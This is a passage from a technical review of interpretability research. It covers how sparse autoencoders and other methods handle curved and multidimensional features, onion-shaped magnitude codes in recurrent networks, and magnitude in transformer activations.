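Researchers usually label an element by looking at the inputs that activate it most, so if an element covers an arc, its label will describe that arc. An element on the month circle might get the label "early spring", which doesn't show that the element is one of a series. On the curve for years, Bhalla and colleagues found some elements that were active for one year in every ten and others that tracked the decade. "Years ending in 7" would be an accurate label for one of the former, but a researcher could easily assume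 that the element was unrelated to any others.

Tiling may also help explain why two training runs often produce different dictionaries. Rotating all 24 elements on the circle by 7.5° gives an equally good dictionary that shares no element with the first. In line with this, Bhalla and colleagues found that elements from different designs matched only weakly. But the designs agreed closely when they compared the elements' activity only on points from a given manifold.

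Steering with a single tile is unreliable for a similar reason. Starting from the point at 0° on the circle, adding the element at 60° with strength 1 gives (1.5, 0.87). This point is at 30°, half the intended turn, and its distance from the centre is 1.73 times the circle's radius. Adding more of the element brings the angle closer to 60° but moves the point further out.

### Whether bigger dictionaries find more concepts

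Michaud and colleagues treat the training of an autoencoder as a budget problem. It has N elements to divide among the features in the data. If feature i occurs with frequency p_i and receives n_i elements, the total loss is

p₁·L₁(n₁) + p₂·L₂(n₂) + …

where L_i(n_i) is the loss that remains for that feature. A feature that is simply present or absent needs one element and gains nothing from a second. If all features were like this, every new element would go to the most common feature not yet covered, and the number of elements would equal the number of features found.

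Each additional element used for a curve reduces the loss a little further, so a curve can take elements that would otherwise represent rare features. Suppose a curve is active on 10% of inputs and one more element would lower its loss on those inputs by 0.001, which lowers the average loss over all inputs by 0.0001. Using the element for a feature that occurs once in 100,000 inputs would lower the average loss by at most 0.00001 if that feature's loss starts at 1, so the element goes to the curve.

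To find out how far this can go, Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α) and that every feature's loss falls as n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

They measured a β of about 0.05 for hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions. One speculative estimate of α, based on how language models improve with size, is 0.34. With these values, a dictionary ten times as large would find only about six times as many features. They also simulated a case in which the most common feature is a curve and all the others are either present or absent. When β was small enough, a dictionary of 100 million elements found only 3 million features, and the remaining elements were used to represent the curve.

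The strongest evidence against this scenario comes from their own experiments. When the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the autoencoders stopped benefiting from extra elements after about two per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. The calendar circles also vary in radius, so they resemble this harmless case.

The encoder may explain the difference. A ReLU element must subtract a fixed threshold to be active only on a narrow arc. With a threshold of 0.97, it is active within about 15° of its direction on a circle of radius 1. With the same threshold, it is active within about 61° at radius 2 and never active at radius 0.5. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the largest activations instead of applying a fixed threshold, so it might still tile a curve whose radius varies. Michaud and colleagues tested only the ReLU design and a close variant.

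There is little evidence that real dictionaries tile curved representations. If they tiled them densely, neighbouring dictionary elements should be nearly parallel. Michaud and colleagues found few such pairs in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 elements with a similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one dictionary they checked, those neighbours were never active. They found more near-duplicates in the vision network InceptionV1, though these may be copies of the same element rather than separate tiles.

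Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real autoencoders waste elements on this scale. The dilution in Llama shows that autoencoders use more elements for a curve than the curve has dimensions, but not that the number keeps rising as dictionaries grow. In Haiku, the character-count elements covered similar ranges in dictionaries of different sizes. Still, the number of elements in a dictionary is a poor estimate of the number of concepts a model represents.

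### Grouping the pieces afterwards

One remedy is to keep the autoencoder and search for elements that belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped elements that point in similar directions. This can miss a captured curve, whose elements may be perpendicular, and it can miss tiles from distant parts of a curve. Bhalla and colleagues instead use the pattern of activity. They set s_i to 1 if element i is active and to −1 if it is not, then fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

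p(s) ∝ exp( Σ J_ij·s_i·s_j + Σ h_i·s_i )

The term h_i accounts for how often element i is active. After controlling for all other elements, the coupling J_ij is positive if elements i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Elements that capture a curve together should have positive couplings, and elements that shatter it should have negative ones. The couplings are strong in both cases, so the method groups elements by the size of J_ij and ignores its sign.

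In a small test with three elements each for colours, days and temperature, the Ising couplings separated the concepts clearly, while similarity of direction did not. A simpler measure, the probability that one element is active given that another is, worked about as well. When applied to a whole dictionary without labels, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new group for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text.

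Dilution is the hardest case for this search method because it mixes positive and negative couplings, and Bhalla and colleagues found that the trained autoencoders were in this regime. They call the search a workaround. Two different concepts that often occur together can also look like parts of one curve.

### Learning subspaces directly

The block-sparse featurizer in *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) replaces each single direction in the dictionary with a block of, for example, three directions. In two of its three versions, it keeps only the few blocks with the largest overall strength for each input. Within an active block, all the strengths can vary freely and can be negative, so one two-dimensional block can hold a whole circle.

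The method models an activation as a sum of a few contributions, each from a manifold that lies in a small subspace. When Fel and colleagues generated artificial data this way, the best-matching block explained 93–97% of the variation in a manifold's contribution, compared with 53% for a TopK autoencoder. Another method, MFA, reached 38%, because it models each input as coming from a single subspace and so can't represent a sum of several.

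They also compared the methods by how many bits it takes to describe an activation. A list of active blocks is shorter than a list of active elements. Choosing 10 blocks out of 1,000 takes 78 bits, while choosing 30 elements out of 3,000 takes 239. Describing the strengths and the remaining error takes additional bits, so larger blocks are not always better. For the vision model DINOv3, the description was shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions. Even blocks that could use up to 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

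In InceptionV1, a feature's label may describe only an arc of a curved representation. Earlier researchers had found neurons that detect curved lines, each over its own range of orientations, and later found autoencoder elements that divide the orientations more finely. One block covered all orientations. As the line turned through 360°, the block's contribution traced loops that went round once, twice and three times, and these three patterns made up 89% of its variation. Some of the earlier detectors had responded equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180°, as expected if they depended on the second pattern.

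*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) reports less favourable results on a similar artificial dataset of 64 line segments and 64 curved manifolds. The table shows how much of each feature's contribution the methods recovered on average (R²).

| Method | Features occur independently | Some features tend to occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Single autoencoder elements | 0.36 | 0.36 |
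| Elements grouped with a PCA-based method | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Elements grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping elements afterwards worked less well when features tended to occur together, while the blocks were unaffected. But some manifolds still split into two nearly perpendicular parts, each in its own block. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained the featurizer ten times, and the manifolds that split varied from run to run. Every manifold fitted into a single block at least once, so no shape was impossible to recover. Changing the number of blocks didn't help, but a rule that makes overlapping blocks compete for a feature raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%.

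The fixed block size also causes the opposite problem, because up to three unrelated straight features can end up in one three-dimensional block. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing block sizes, but training failed to match blocks to features. They found that most features in real vision models were spread over several blocks.

Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, used labelled objects in photographs to steer the training of such blocks. In blinded reviews, they used a language model to judge whether the image regions that most strongly activate a block share a specific meaning. The guided blocks scored 93%, compared with 68% for blocks trained with the same labels but without GGF's special starting point and adaptive weighting. The advantage partly extended to kinds of objects left out of the guidance. However, the method needs labels, and these tests measure whether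 a block gathers one concept, not whether it recovers the shape of a curve.

### Fitting a curve to labelled examples

If researchers know which quantity to look for, they can fit its curve without a dictionary. Sarfati and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each of nine values along their curve of means, deliberately tiling it with pieces in a known order. They could estimate the probe for a mean of 350 from the probes for 300 and 400 without retraining.

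Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, proposes a more general method, the Manifold Probe. It assumes that an activation x is the sum of a point φ(z) on the curve, where z is the known quantity, and a contribution from everything else in the text. An ordinary probe tries to predict z itself. The Manifold Probe looks for whichever function f of z a linear probe can predict best, by minimising the average of

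(f(z) − w·x − b)²

over f, the probe's weights w and the constant b. The function must have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, since otherwise f = 0 would be a perfect but useless solution. The method then repeats the search for a second function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. For a perfect weekday circle, the first two functions would be a cosine and a sine. Finally, a regression finds the direction u that goes with each function, and the curve is

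φ(z) = u₁·f₁(z) + u₂·f₂(z) + …

Modell applied the probe to Llama 2 7B using the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books, and the locations of 17,381 places in the United States. The best-predicted function of time was almost exactly the year, as earlier work with linear probes had found. Other functions were predictable too, and after a rotation they roughly separated the decades. The functions of location picked out many individual states.

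To test whether the model uses the curve of dates, Modell added 100·φ(z) to the activation at the end of a work's title, for target years from 1950 to 2020. The model's answers moved towards the target year, most strongly around layers 8 and 14, and the effect vanished by about layer 20. Steering only partly worked, and how well it worked depended heavily on the target year. Steering towards the 1950s often stopped the model from giving a year at all.

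The method cannot discover a concept that nobody has labelled. It also assumes that the rest of the text's meaning is independent of the quantity. Release dates probably violate this assumption, because musical styles and film genres change over time, so part of the fitted curve may represent style. Modell warns that large models may require tens of thousands of labelled examples.

### Concepts as convex regions

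Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, suggest that the basic unit might be a bounded region. In their Minkowski representation hypothesis, landmark points called archetypes fall into groups. Within a group, a concept's position is a weighted average of the archetypes, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The possible averages fill a convex region, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. An activation is the sum of one point from each of a few groups' regions, and the set of all such sums is a Minkowski sum.

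For example, one group might contain "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", and another "near" and "far". The activation for a rather cat-like rabbit in the middle distance could be

(0.8 · rabbit + 0.2 · cat) + (0.5 · near + 0.5 · far)

Contributions from different groups still add up, so composition as addition holds. Intensity as scaling fails because no weight can exceed 1. Steering towards "rabbit" would therefore have a limit, beyond which the activations would no longer be meaningful.

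The argument for the hypothesis is based on the attention mechanism. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with weights that sum to 1, and the layer adds the outputs of its heads. Fel and colleagues prove that the result has the required form. But the vectors that a head averages depend on the input, while the hypothesis requires a fixed set of archetypes. The proof also covers only the output of attention, and the residual stream also contains the output of the MLPs.

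They acknowledge that their evidence from the vision model DINOv2 is preliminary. Straight lines between two activations quickly left the region where real activations lie, while paths through neighbouring activations stayed close to it, but any curved manifold would show the same pattern. They also found that averages of about ten archetypes per image reconstructed the activations as well as a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 elements. This comparison gives the archetypes an advantage because they were fitted to each image separately, while the autoencoder used one dictionary for all images.

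Llama's weekday representations fit the hypothesis poorly. If the seven days were archetypes in one group, a sentence ambiguous between two days should produce an activation that is a weighted average of both, but Gupta and colleagues found most such activations near the spoke of a single day. The hypothesis concerns vision models, though, and the paper that proposed it did not test it on language.

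Even if the hypothesis is true, the activations of one layer are not enough to identify the groups. For example, a regular hexagon is the Minkowski sum of two triangles, one upside down. It is also the Minkowski sum of three line segments at 60° to one another. Someone who sees only the hexagon can't tell whether the network combines two concepts with three archetypes each or three concepts with two each. Fel and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general, and suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to resolve it.

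## Onion representations in recurrent networks

A sparse autoencoder can cover a curve with fixed directions because different parts of the curve lie in different directions. Some small recurrent networks, however, store a sequence of tokens without giving each position its own direction. They add the tokens' vectors together and encode each token's position only in the size of its vector. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) call this an onion representation in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. The first token is the outermost layer, which the network has to remove before it can read the second.

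### The repeat task

A recurrent network keeps a single vector, its state, which it updates after each token. Anything it needs to remember about the sequence has to fit into that vector. Csordás and colleagues studied the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which at step t computes a candidate vector u_t from the current token and the previous state, then blends the two:

h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_(t−1) + z_t ⊙ u_t

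Here h_t is the state and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The update gate z_t has one number between 0 and 1 for each entry of the state. An entry with a gate of 0 keeps its old value, and an entry with a gate of 1 takes the new one. The network computes the gate from the current token x_t and the previous state:

z_t = σ(W·x_t + U·h_(t−1) + b)

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and W, U and b are learned. (A second gate controls how much of the previous state goes into the candidate.)

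In the repeat task, the network reads a random sequence of one to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then a marker, after which it must repeat the sequence in order. Each token it produces becomes its next input. Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs with states of 48 to 1,024 entries on a million sequences and tested them on 5,000 new ones. The smallest network repeated 95% of the sequences without error, the one with 64 entries repeated 97%, and the larger ones repeated nearly all of them.

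### Looking for a subspace for each position

Csordás and colleagues first hypothesized that the state has a separate subspace for each position, as the linear representation hypothesis would suggest. They tested this with a variant of distributed alignment search, the method that Feucht and colleagues later applied to month arithmetic. The variant learns a rotation of the state and assigns each rotated dimension to at most one position. Csordás and colleagues then copied the subspaces of some positions from one run into another. If the hypothesis is correct, copying positions 1 and 3 from a run on "b k a m" into a run on "x d y c" should make the network repeat "b d a c".

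This worked for the two largest sizes and failed completely for the two smallest, so the second hypothesis was that the subspaces hold pairs of neighbouring tokens. Pairs would suit a network that receives its own output, because after producing "d" it could find a stored pair that begins with "d" and output the second token. A sequence such as "d a d c" contains two such pairs, so the network would need an additional mechanism to handle repeated tokens. The table shows how often each kind of intervention produced exactly the intended sequence. It includes the onion intervention, which tests the third hypothesis.

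| Size of the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per token | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| One subspace per pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The test in the first row is harder than the other two because it changes about half of the positions at once instead of one token at a time. This cannot explain the zeros, because if single changes worked 87% of the time and were independent, four at once would still succeed 57% of the time.

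A failed search could also mean that the method doesn't work on small networks. Csordás and colleagues checked this by training GRUs that received only a blank token at each step of the repeat phase. At size 64, the search for pairs succeeded in 95% of cases, and at size 128, the search for single tokens succeeded in every case. The method can therefore find subspaces in networks this small if the subspaces exist.

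### Gates that close gradually

The third hypothesis came from looking at the update gates. In the network of size 1,024, the gates close sharply, at different positions in the sequence. In the network of size 64, they all close gradually and together.

Suppose for simplicity that the candidate vector depends only on the current token. The blending formula then makes the state after three tokens a weighted sum of the three candidate vectors, and the gates determine the weights.

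| Gate at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Weight of token 1 | Weight of token 2 | Weight of token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A constant gate gives the latest token the largest magnitude, which would suit repeating a sequence backwards. A gate that closes gradually gives the first token the largest magnitude and each later token a smaller one, as in the small network. In the last row, the gate shuts after the second step, so this entry of the state holds only the second token. A group of such entries forms a subspace for position 2, as in the large network.

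To test whether the small networks use these weights, Csordás and colleagues learned a vector E for each token and a scale s for each position j:

s_j = g ⊙ γ^j + β·j + b

The parameters g, γ, β and b each have one number per entry of the state, and the power applies to each entry separately. To replace a token at position j, they added the scaled difference between the new token's vector and the old one's:

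h_new = h + s_j ⊙ (E[new] − E[old])

At size 64, this produced the intended sequence 87% of the time. A control fixed γ and β at 1, which removes the exponential term's dependence on position, and accuracy fell to 21%. The control still allows the scale to change linearly with position, and the learned vectors can absorb the slope. The drop therefore suggests that the network needs a scale that shrinks by a factor at each position, rather than by a fixed amount.

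### Two tokens in a plane

In a two-entry example of the code, token a is (1, 0) and token b is (0, 1). The state is the sum of the first token's vector at scale 1 and the second token's vector at scale 0.1.

| Sequence | State | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| bb | (0, 1.1) | b | b |
| ba | (0.1, 1) | b | a |
| ab | (1, 0.1) | a | b |
| aa | (1.1, 0) | a | a |

The two entries always add up to 1.1, so the four states lie on one line, at x = 0, 0.1, 1 and 1.1. The first token is easy to read because it is "a" if x is above 0.5. But the second token alternates along the line, in the order b, a, b, a. A linear probe with a threshold can cut the line at only one point, so it can't separate the a's from the b's.

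Peeling recovers the second token. In the state (1, 0.1), the first entry is larger, so the first token is "a". Subtracting 1 × (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.1), where the second entry is larger, so the second token is "b". The GRU can do this subtraction because it receives the token it has just produced as feedback.

The intervention also works here. Changing the second token from "b" to "a" means adding 0.1 × (1, −1), which turns (1, 0.1) into (1.1, 0), the state for "aa". The same displacement turns "bb" into "ba". Changing the first token from "b" to "a" means adding (1, −1), which points in the same direction but is ten times as long.

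In longer sequences, the scales must shrink fast enough for the first token's component to remain the largest. If each scale is 0.7 times the previous one, "abb" has the state (1, 0.7 + 0.49) = (1, 1.19), and the network would wrongly output "b" first. With a factor below 0.5, all later tokens together cannot outweigh the current one. Csordás and colleagues built a toy model with a fixed factor of 0.4 that adds tokens to a vector and subtracts them as it outputs them. It learned only the token vectors and the final readout, and all five training runs reached perfect accuracy.

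### Why a linear probe fails

More dimensions do not help as long as each position has a single scale. Let p and q be a probe's responses to the vectors for "a" and "b", and let the first position's scale s₁ be larger than the second's, s₂. To detect "a" in second place, the probe must respond more to "aa" than to "ab", and more to "ba" than to "ab". The two differences are

s₂ · (p − q) and (s₂ − s₁) · (p − q)

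Both would have to be positive, but s₂ is positive and s₂ − s₁ is negative, so the two always have opposite signs. Therefore, no linear threshold can read the second token, regardless of the number of dimensions or how the token vectors are arranged.

The trained networks behave this way. Csordás and colleagues trained several kinds of probe on the final states of the size-64 networks and compared the ordinary GRUs with GRUs trained without feedback.

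| Probe | GRU trained with feedback | GRU trained without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1% | 89% |
| Feedforward network | 4% | 95% |
| New GRU decoder without feedback | 25% | 98% |
| New GRU decoder with feedback | 98% | 100% |
| Onion probe | 97% | 96% |

The onion probe classifies the token with the largest magnitude, subtracts its vector at the appropriate scale, and repeats. It works almost perfectly, while probes that produce the whole sequence in one step fail. A score of 1% is below the 3% expected from guessing single tokens, so these scores presumably measure accuracy on whole sequences. If so, they would not reveal whether a linear probe reads the first token well and the rest badly, as the two-token example predicts.

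A network without recurrence might still be able to decode the state, even though the feedforward probe failed. In the two-token example, a function can identify both tokens at once by checking which of four intervals x falls into. But nine positions and 30 symbols give almost 20 trillion full-length sequences, and a network that decodes them in one step has to separate far more regions than one that peels off tokens one at a time.

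The proof has an exception because the learned scale s_j has a separate number for each entry of the state, so different entries can shrink at different rates. Suppose two entries both record whether a token is "a", but one stores the second token at 0.1 of the first token's scale and the other at 0.5. Subtracting the first entry from the second cancels the first token and leaves 0.4 times the second, which a linear probe can read. A code that fits the onion formula may therefore be linear.

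The onion intervention also works on the large networks, although their tokens have separate subspaces. Csordás and colleagues suggest that this is because it imitates sharply closing gates by combining entries with different rates of decay. Its success at size 64 is therefore weak evidence of a magnitude code on its own. The case for a magnitude code also depends on the failure of the subspace searches and the linear probe, and all of these results agree at sizes 48 and 64.

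### Addition survives, scaling and readability fail

An idealised onion code satisfies composition as addition, the first of Olah's two conditions for a linear representation. The state is a sum with one term per token, and each term is independent of the tokens at other positions, so the same displacement can change the second token whatever the first one is. In the trained networks this holds only approximately, since the candidate vector also depends on the previous state and about one intervention in eight fails at size 64.

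Scaling a feature's vector does not scale the feature's intensity in an onion representation, because magnitude indicates position. In the example, making the vector for "a in second place" ten times as long gives the vector for "a in first place". A researcher who steers by adding more and more of the second-place vector would at first reinforce the second token and eventually overwrite the first.

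Linear readability also fails, because any linear probe that outputs 1 for (0.1, 0), "a in second place", must output 10 for (1, 0), "a in first place". In Garg and colleagues' terms, the idealised onion code represents its features linearly but does not make them linearly accessible. In their theory, linear representation and linear accessibility differ in how many dimensions a network needs, but here extra dimensions would make no difference because the vectors are parallel.

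Whether the features are one-dimensional depends on how one lists them. If "a in first place" and "a in second place" are two features, each has a fixed vector and the sum has the form that Elhage and colleagues gave in 2022, except that the two features share one direction. If token and position are separate features, token identity has directions but position does not. Csordás and colleagues take the second view and present the onion as a counterexample to the strong form of the hypothesis, arguing that any direction cuts across several layers. Lee and colleagues classify it the same way in their survey, which lists only the GRU for this kind of representation. Under the first list, the hypothesis holds as worded but is much less useful, because a researcher who finds the shared direction can't tell from it which of the two features is present.

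For onion representations, Csordás and colleagues propose that the state's features be the vectors of the tokens that the onion probe reads, plus a remainder for the rest of the state. The state is a weighted sum of these features, as in a sparse autoencoder's decoder. Extracting the features from the state takes one round of classification and subtraction per token, whereas a standard sparse autoencoder's encoder works in a single step.

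### Small states, feedback and fixed order

Networks seem to learn an onion only when they have both limited space and the feedback that lets them peel it. An onion takes less space than a linear code. With 30 symbols and nine positions, a linear code needs 270 distinguishable directions (Csordás and colleagues give 300), while an onion needs only 30. Still, 64 entries are enough for a largely linear code. In the control experiment, a network of size 64 without feedback repeated practically every sequence, and a linear probe could decode 89% of its states. With feedback, networks of the same size learned the onion instead. The large networks also had feedback, but they learned separate subspaces.

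The code also suits only certain tasks, because a network has to read the tokens in order. It can read from the first token to the last or, if the scales grow instead of shrinking, from the last to the first. Starting from the first token, it would have to peel off four tokens to reach the fifth. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say it is unclear whether such codes are useful in more complex tasks.

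Numerical precision is another limit. In the toy model with a factor of 0.4, the ninth token has a scale of 0.4⁸, or about 0.0007. In bf16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart, so rounding would erase the ninth token from an entry that also holds the first. The trained GRUs still learned onion codes easily in bf16. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the networks spread the information over many redundant entries, but they did not measure how many tokens a state of a given size can hold.

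The original experiments covered only GRUs on random tokens. Csordás and colleagues expected similar representations in other gated networks and thought they were possible in transformers and state-space models.

### A spiral in a network that repeats words

*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) tested the onion representation on an LSTM, a related gated network with two state vectors, each with 128 entries. Other researchers had trained this network to repeat the 30,000 most frequent English words as sequences of phonemes (speech sounds). The network has to distinguish "gum" from "mug", which contain the same phonemes in a different order.

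They first measured how much each phoneme changes the state. The change was largest for the first phoneme and shrank along the word, as expected for an onion representation. In untrained networks of the same design, the size stayed flat, so the decline comes from training. However, the direction of the change also depended on position. The same phoneme changed the state in similar directions at neighbouring positions and in nearly perpendicular directions at distant ones. If position affected only magnitude, the direction would be the same at every position.

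Momeni and colleagues therefore proposed a spiral, in which a phoneme's contribution shrinks and turns as its position advances. The formula rotates the list of scaling factors rather than the phoneme's own vector, so individual factors can rise, fall and change sign along the word. Momeni and colleagues compared several formulas for the scale, using the same kind of intervention as Csordás and colleagues. The table gives the accuracy of edits that turn a real word into a made-up one.

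| How the scale depends on position | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One freely chosen number per position | 64% |
| A straight line for each entry | 66% |
| The onion formula | 65% |
| Exponential decay for each entry | 65% |
| Exponential decay with rotation (spiral) | 73% |
| Eight freely chosen numbers per position | 78% |

The first row is the strict magnitude code, since all positions share one pattern of scaling and differ only in a single number. It is about four fifths as successful as the best formula, so magnitude accounts for most of these edits' success, and changes of direction add a smaller part. The onion formula does no better than a straight line, so an exponential scale doesn't seem essential to the LSTM's code. In the GRU, by contrast, the control limited to a straight line reached only 21%.

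The spiral outperforms the onion mainly from the fourth position onwards, where decay alone leaves the scales close together. Adding rotation to exponential decay raised accuracy from 64% to 72%, but adding it to the onion formula lowered accuracy from 65% to 62%. The difference between spiral and onion is modest, given that a different starting point for the learned phoneme vectors changed the spiral's accuracy from 72% to 81%. When both the original and the edited word were real, spiral and onion each succeeded in more than 99% of cases.

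Giving each position its own subspace achieved 0% accuracy for made-up words, and giving each pair of positions a subspace achieved 17%. For edits between two real words, accuracy rose to 57% and 70%. The decoder may help here by turning a damaged state into the nearest familiar word. A similar effect could explain why the spiral's accuracy rose from 72% to 87% when Momeni and colleagues excluded words with three-phoneme sequences absent from the training words. They conclude that the statistics of English shape the positional code, but the decoder may just be less tolerant of small errors when the target is an unlikely word.

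A code that turns with position challenges linearity less than a pure onion does. If the same phoneme points in nearly perpendicular directions at the first and last positions, a linear probe can distinguish them, although neighbouring positions still overlap. Momeni and colleagues did not report linear probes for single positions, so it is unknown how far linear readability fails in this network. They suggest testing whether the angle between positions grows towards 90° in larger networks. If it does, the spiral would be an intermediate stage between the onion and separate subspaces.

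Tensor products, an older framework for binding items to positions, describe this range of codes. The network multiplies every entry of an item's vector by every entry of its position's vector, then adds up the results for all items. If the position vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each position gets its own subspace, and two-entry tokens need a state with four entries. If the single numbers 1 and 0.1 replace the position vectors, the same formula gives the two-entry onion code. Momeni and colleagues treat onion and spiral codes as compressed tensor products that keep only some of these multiplications.

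They also looked for the code in people, using recordings from 59 electrodes in the auditory cortex of nine epilepsy patients listening to short sentences. The change in brain activity from one phoneme to the next became smaller later in the word (a rank correlation of −0.38 with position), and the decline was still present when they compared phonemes that were about equally predictable. This is only a correlation, and a response that fades after the start of a word for some other reason would look the same. The data also contained too few repetitions to test for rotation.

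### State-space models

State-space models, such as Mamba, are recurrent networks that compete with transformers as language models. Their core is a linear update, h_t = A·h_(t−1) + B·x_t, which multiplies the old state by a matrix A and then adds the new token's vector. After s further steps, that vector becomes Aˢ·B·x. If A halves vectors and turns them by 90° at each step, a token stored as (1, 0) becomes (0, 0.5), then (−0.25, 0), continuing along a spiral. Without the turn, only the magnitude would indicate a token's age.

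Shi and colleagues describe work by Sharma and colleagues (2026) on how recurrent networks divide limited space among features of different ages. A network storing d features for τ steps must distinguish d × (τ + 1) combinations of feature and age. With a two-dimensional state, the networks maintained five features when they had to output them immediately, three after one step, two after two steps, and one after three or more. Networks with a nonlinear update can also use a ReLU to erase old contents from the state.

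A state-space model would have more difficulty building an onion in the order that Csordás and colleagues found. With a fixed A that shrinks the state, the latest token always has the largest magnitude. Mamba can vary its update based on the layer's current input, but not directly on its state, whereas a GRU's gates can close in response to what the state already contains. A later layer of Mamba could still do something similar if earlier layers passed on the token's position.

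As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published test of onion representations in a state-space language model. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports that probes trained on the final state of a small Mamba model had exactly zero correlation with the right answers on a test of grammatical acceptability, in all three runs. A probe that gives every sentence the same answer would score zero too. This result is not evidence of an onion, because a probe can fail for many reasons, and the study's explanation involves other defects, such as outputs that all point in similar directions.

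### Magnitude in transformers

A transformer has less need to pack a sequence into one vector, because attention can read a separate vector for each earlier token. Peeling also takes one step per token, and a transformer has only a fixed number of layers to do it in. But the usual rescaling of activations before each step of computation would not rule out an onion representation. Dividing (1, 0.1) by its length leaves the first token's component ten times as large as the second's, and the onion probe itself rescales the state before each classification.

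Transformers can have a simpler magnitude code for position. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) studies models that receive no explicit information about token order. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and with random initial weights it attends to them almost equally. The output at position i is then roughly an average of i independent vectors, so its variance is 1/i that of a single vector. The output's typical length at the fourth position is therefore half its length at the first, and at the hundredth it is a tenth. *LEDiT* (2025) proves a similar result for transformers that generate images, assuming that attention scores and values are random and independent.

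This code resembles the onion in that a vector's magnitude indicates position. If the outputs point in random directions, no linear probe can read the position, because positive and negative responses cancel at every magnitude. But each vector holds the position of only one token, so no other tokens have to be removed before reading it. Both derivations also assume randomness that training partly removes, so they show that position information is available in the magnitude, but not how much a trained model depends on it.

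Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, tested how much magnitude matters in trained language models. They changed either the length or the direction of activations in the middle layers of Pythia-410M, moving each vector the same distance either way. For a vector of length 20, moving it a distance of 5 means either multiplying it by 0.75 or 1.25, or turning it by about 14° in a random direction.

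| Change of size 5 | Increase in prediction error (loss) | Accuracy on subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.5% |
| Length | 0.70 | 69.1% |
| Direction | 3.76 | 87.9% |

Changing a vector's direction damaged next-token prediction much more than changing its length, while changing its length did more damage to the choice between sentences such as "the dogs run" and "the dogs runs". Vardhan and Teja suggest that length encodes a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical structure. The correlation between length and depth was only 0.14, so depth accounts for about 2% of the variation in length.

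The damage may have a simpler explanation than a variable stored in the length. Each layer of Pythia rescales its input, so multiplying the residual stream by 0.75 hardly changes what the next layer computes, but it shrinks what earlier layers added relative to what the next layer adds. Repeating this at eight layers upsets the balance between old and new information. The results also varied with the architecture. In OPT-1.3B, direction again mattered more for prediction, but in TinyLlama, which uses a different kind of rescaling, small changes in length did about five times as much damage as changes in direction.

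These experiments show that transformers are sensitive to the length of their activations. For the GRU, Csordás and colleagues could choose a position, compute its scale, and change the token there without affecting the others. A comparable test in Pythia would set the length of a word's activation to the value typical of another grammatical depth and check whether the model then treats the word as being at that depth.

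## Whether the counterexamples refine the feature picture or refute it

A weekday circle and an onion code both conflict with the claim that every feature has its own direction, but the onion code is harder to reconcile with it. Researchers can accommodate the circle by replacing a line with a plane. The onion code changes what a vector's length means, and most of the standard tools depend on the usual meaning. Researchers also disagree about how broadly "feature" can be defined before the hypothesis stops making predictions.

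### What changes when a feature needs a plane

Engels and colleagues present their multidimensional superposition hypothesis as an update to the original superposition hypothesis. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of July 2024, Olah wrote that most work in mechanistic interpretability could adapt to multidimensional features with little change, and that some of it might get easier. But if addition or scaling failed, he wrote, researchers would have to start over and rethink how they interpret a network's weights.

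A small calculation shows why. A neuron in the next layer takes the dot product of its weights w with the activation. A one-dimensional feature with direction W and strength x adds (w · W) × x to this total, so the single number w · W describes the connection between feature and neuron on every input. For a feature that occupies a plane, the connection takes two numbers. Suppose they are 0.6 and 0.8, and the feature is the weekday circle with Monday at 0°. A day at angle θ then adds

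0.6 · cos θ + 0.8 · sin θ = cos(θ − 53°)

This is 0.60 for Monday, 1.00 for Tuesday, 0.65 for Wednesday and −0.19 for Thursday. Tuesday adds the most, whatever other features are present.

In the two-token onion code, by contrast, a weight connects a neuron to the token "a" but not to a specific position. If a feature's vector depends on which other features are present, as the results on the mean and spread of a distribution suggest, no fixed set of numbers describes a neuron's connection to that feature.

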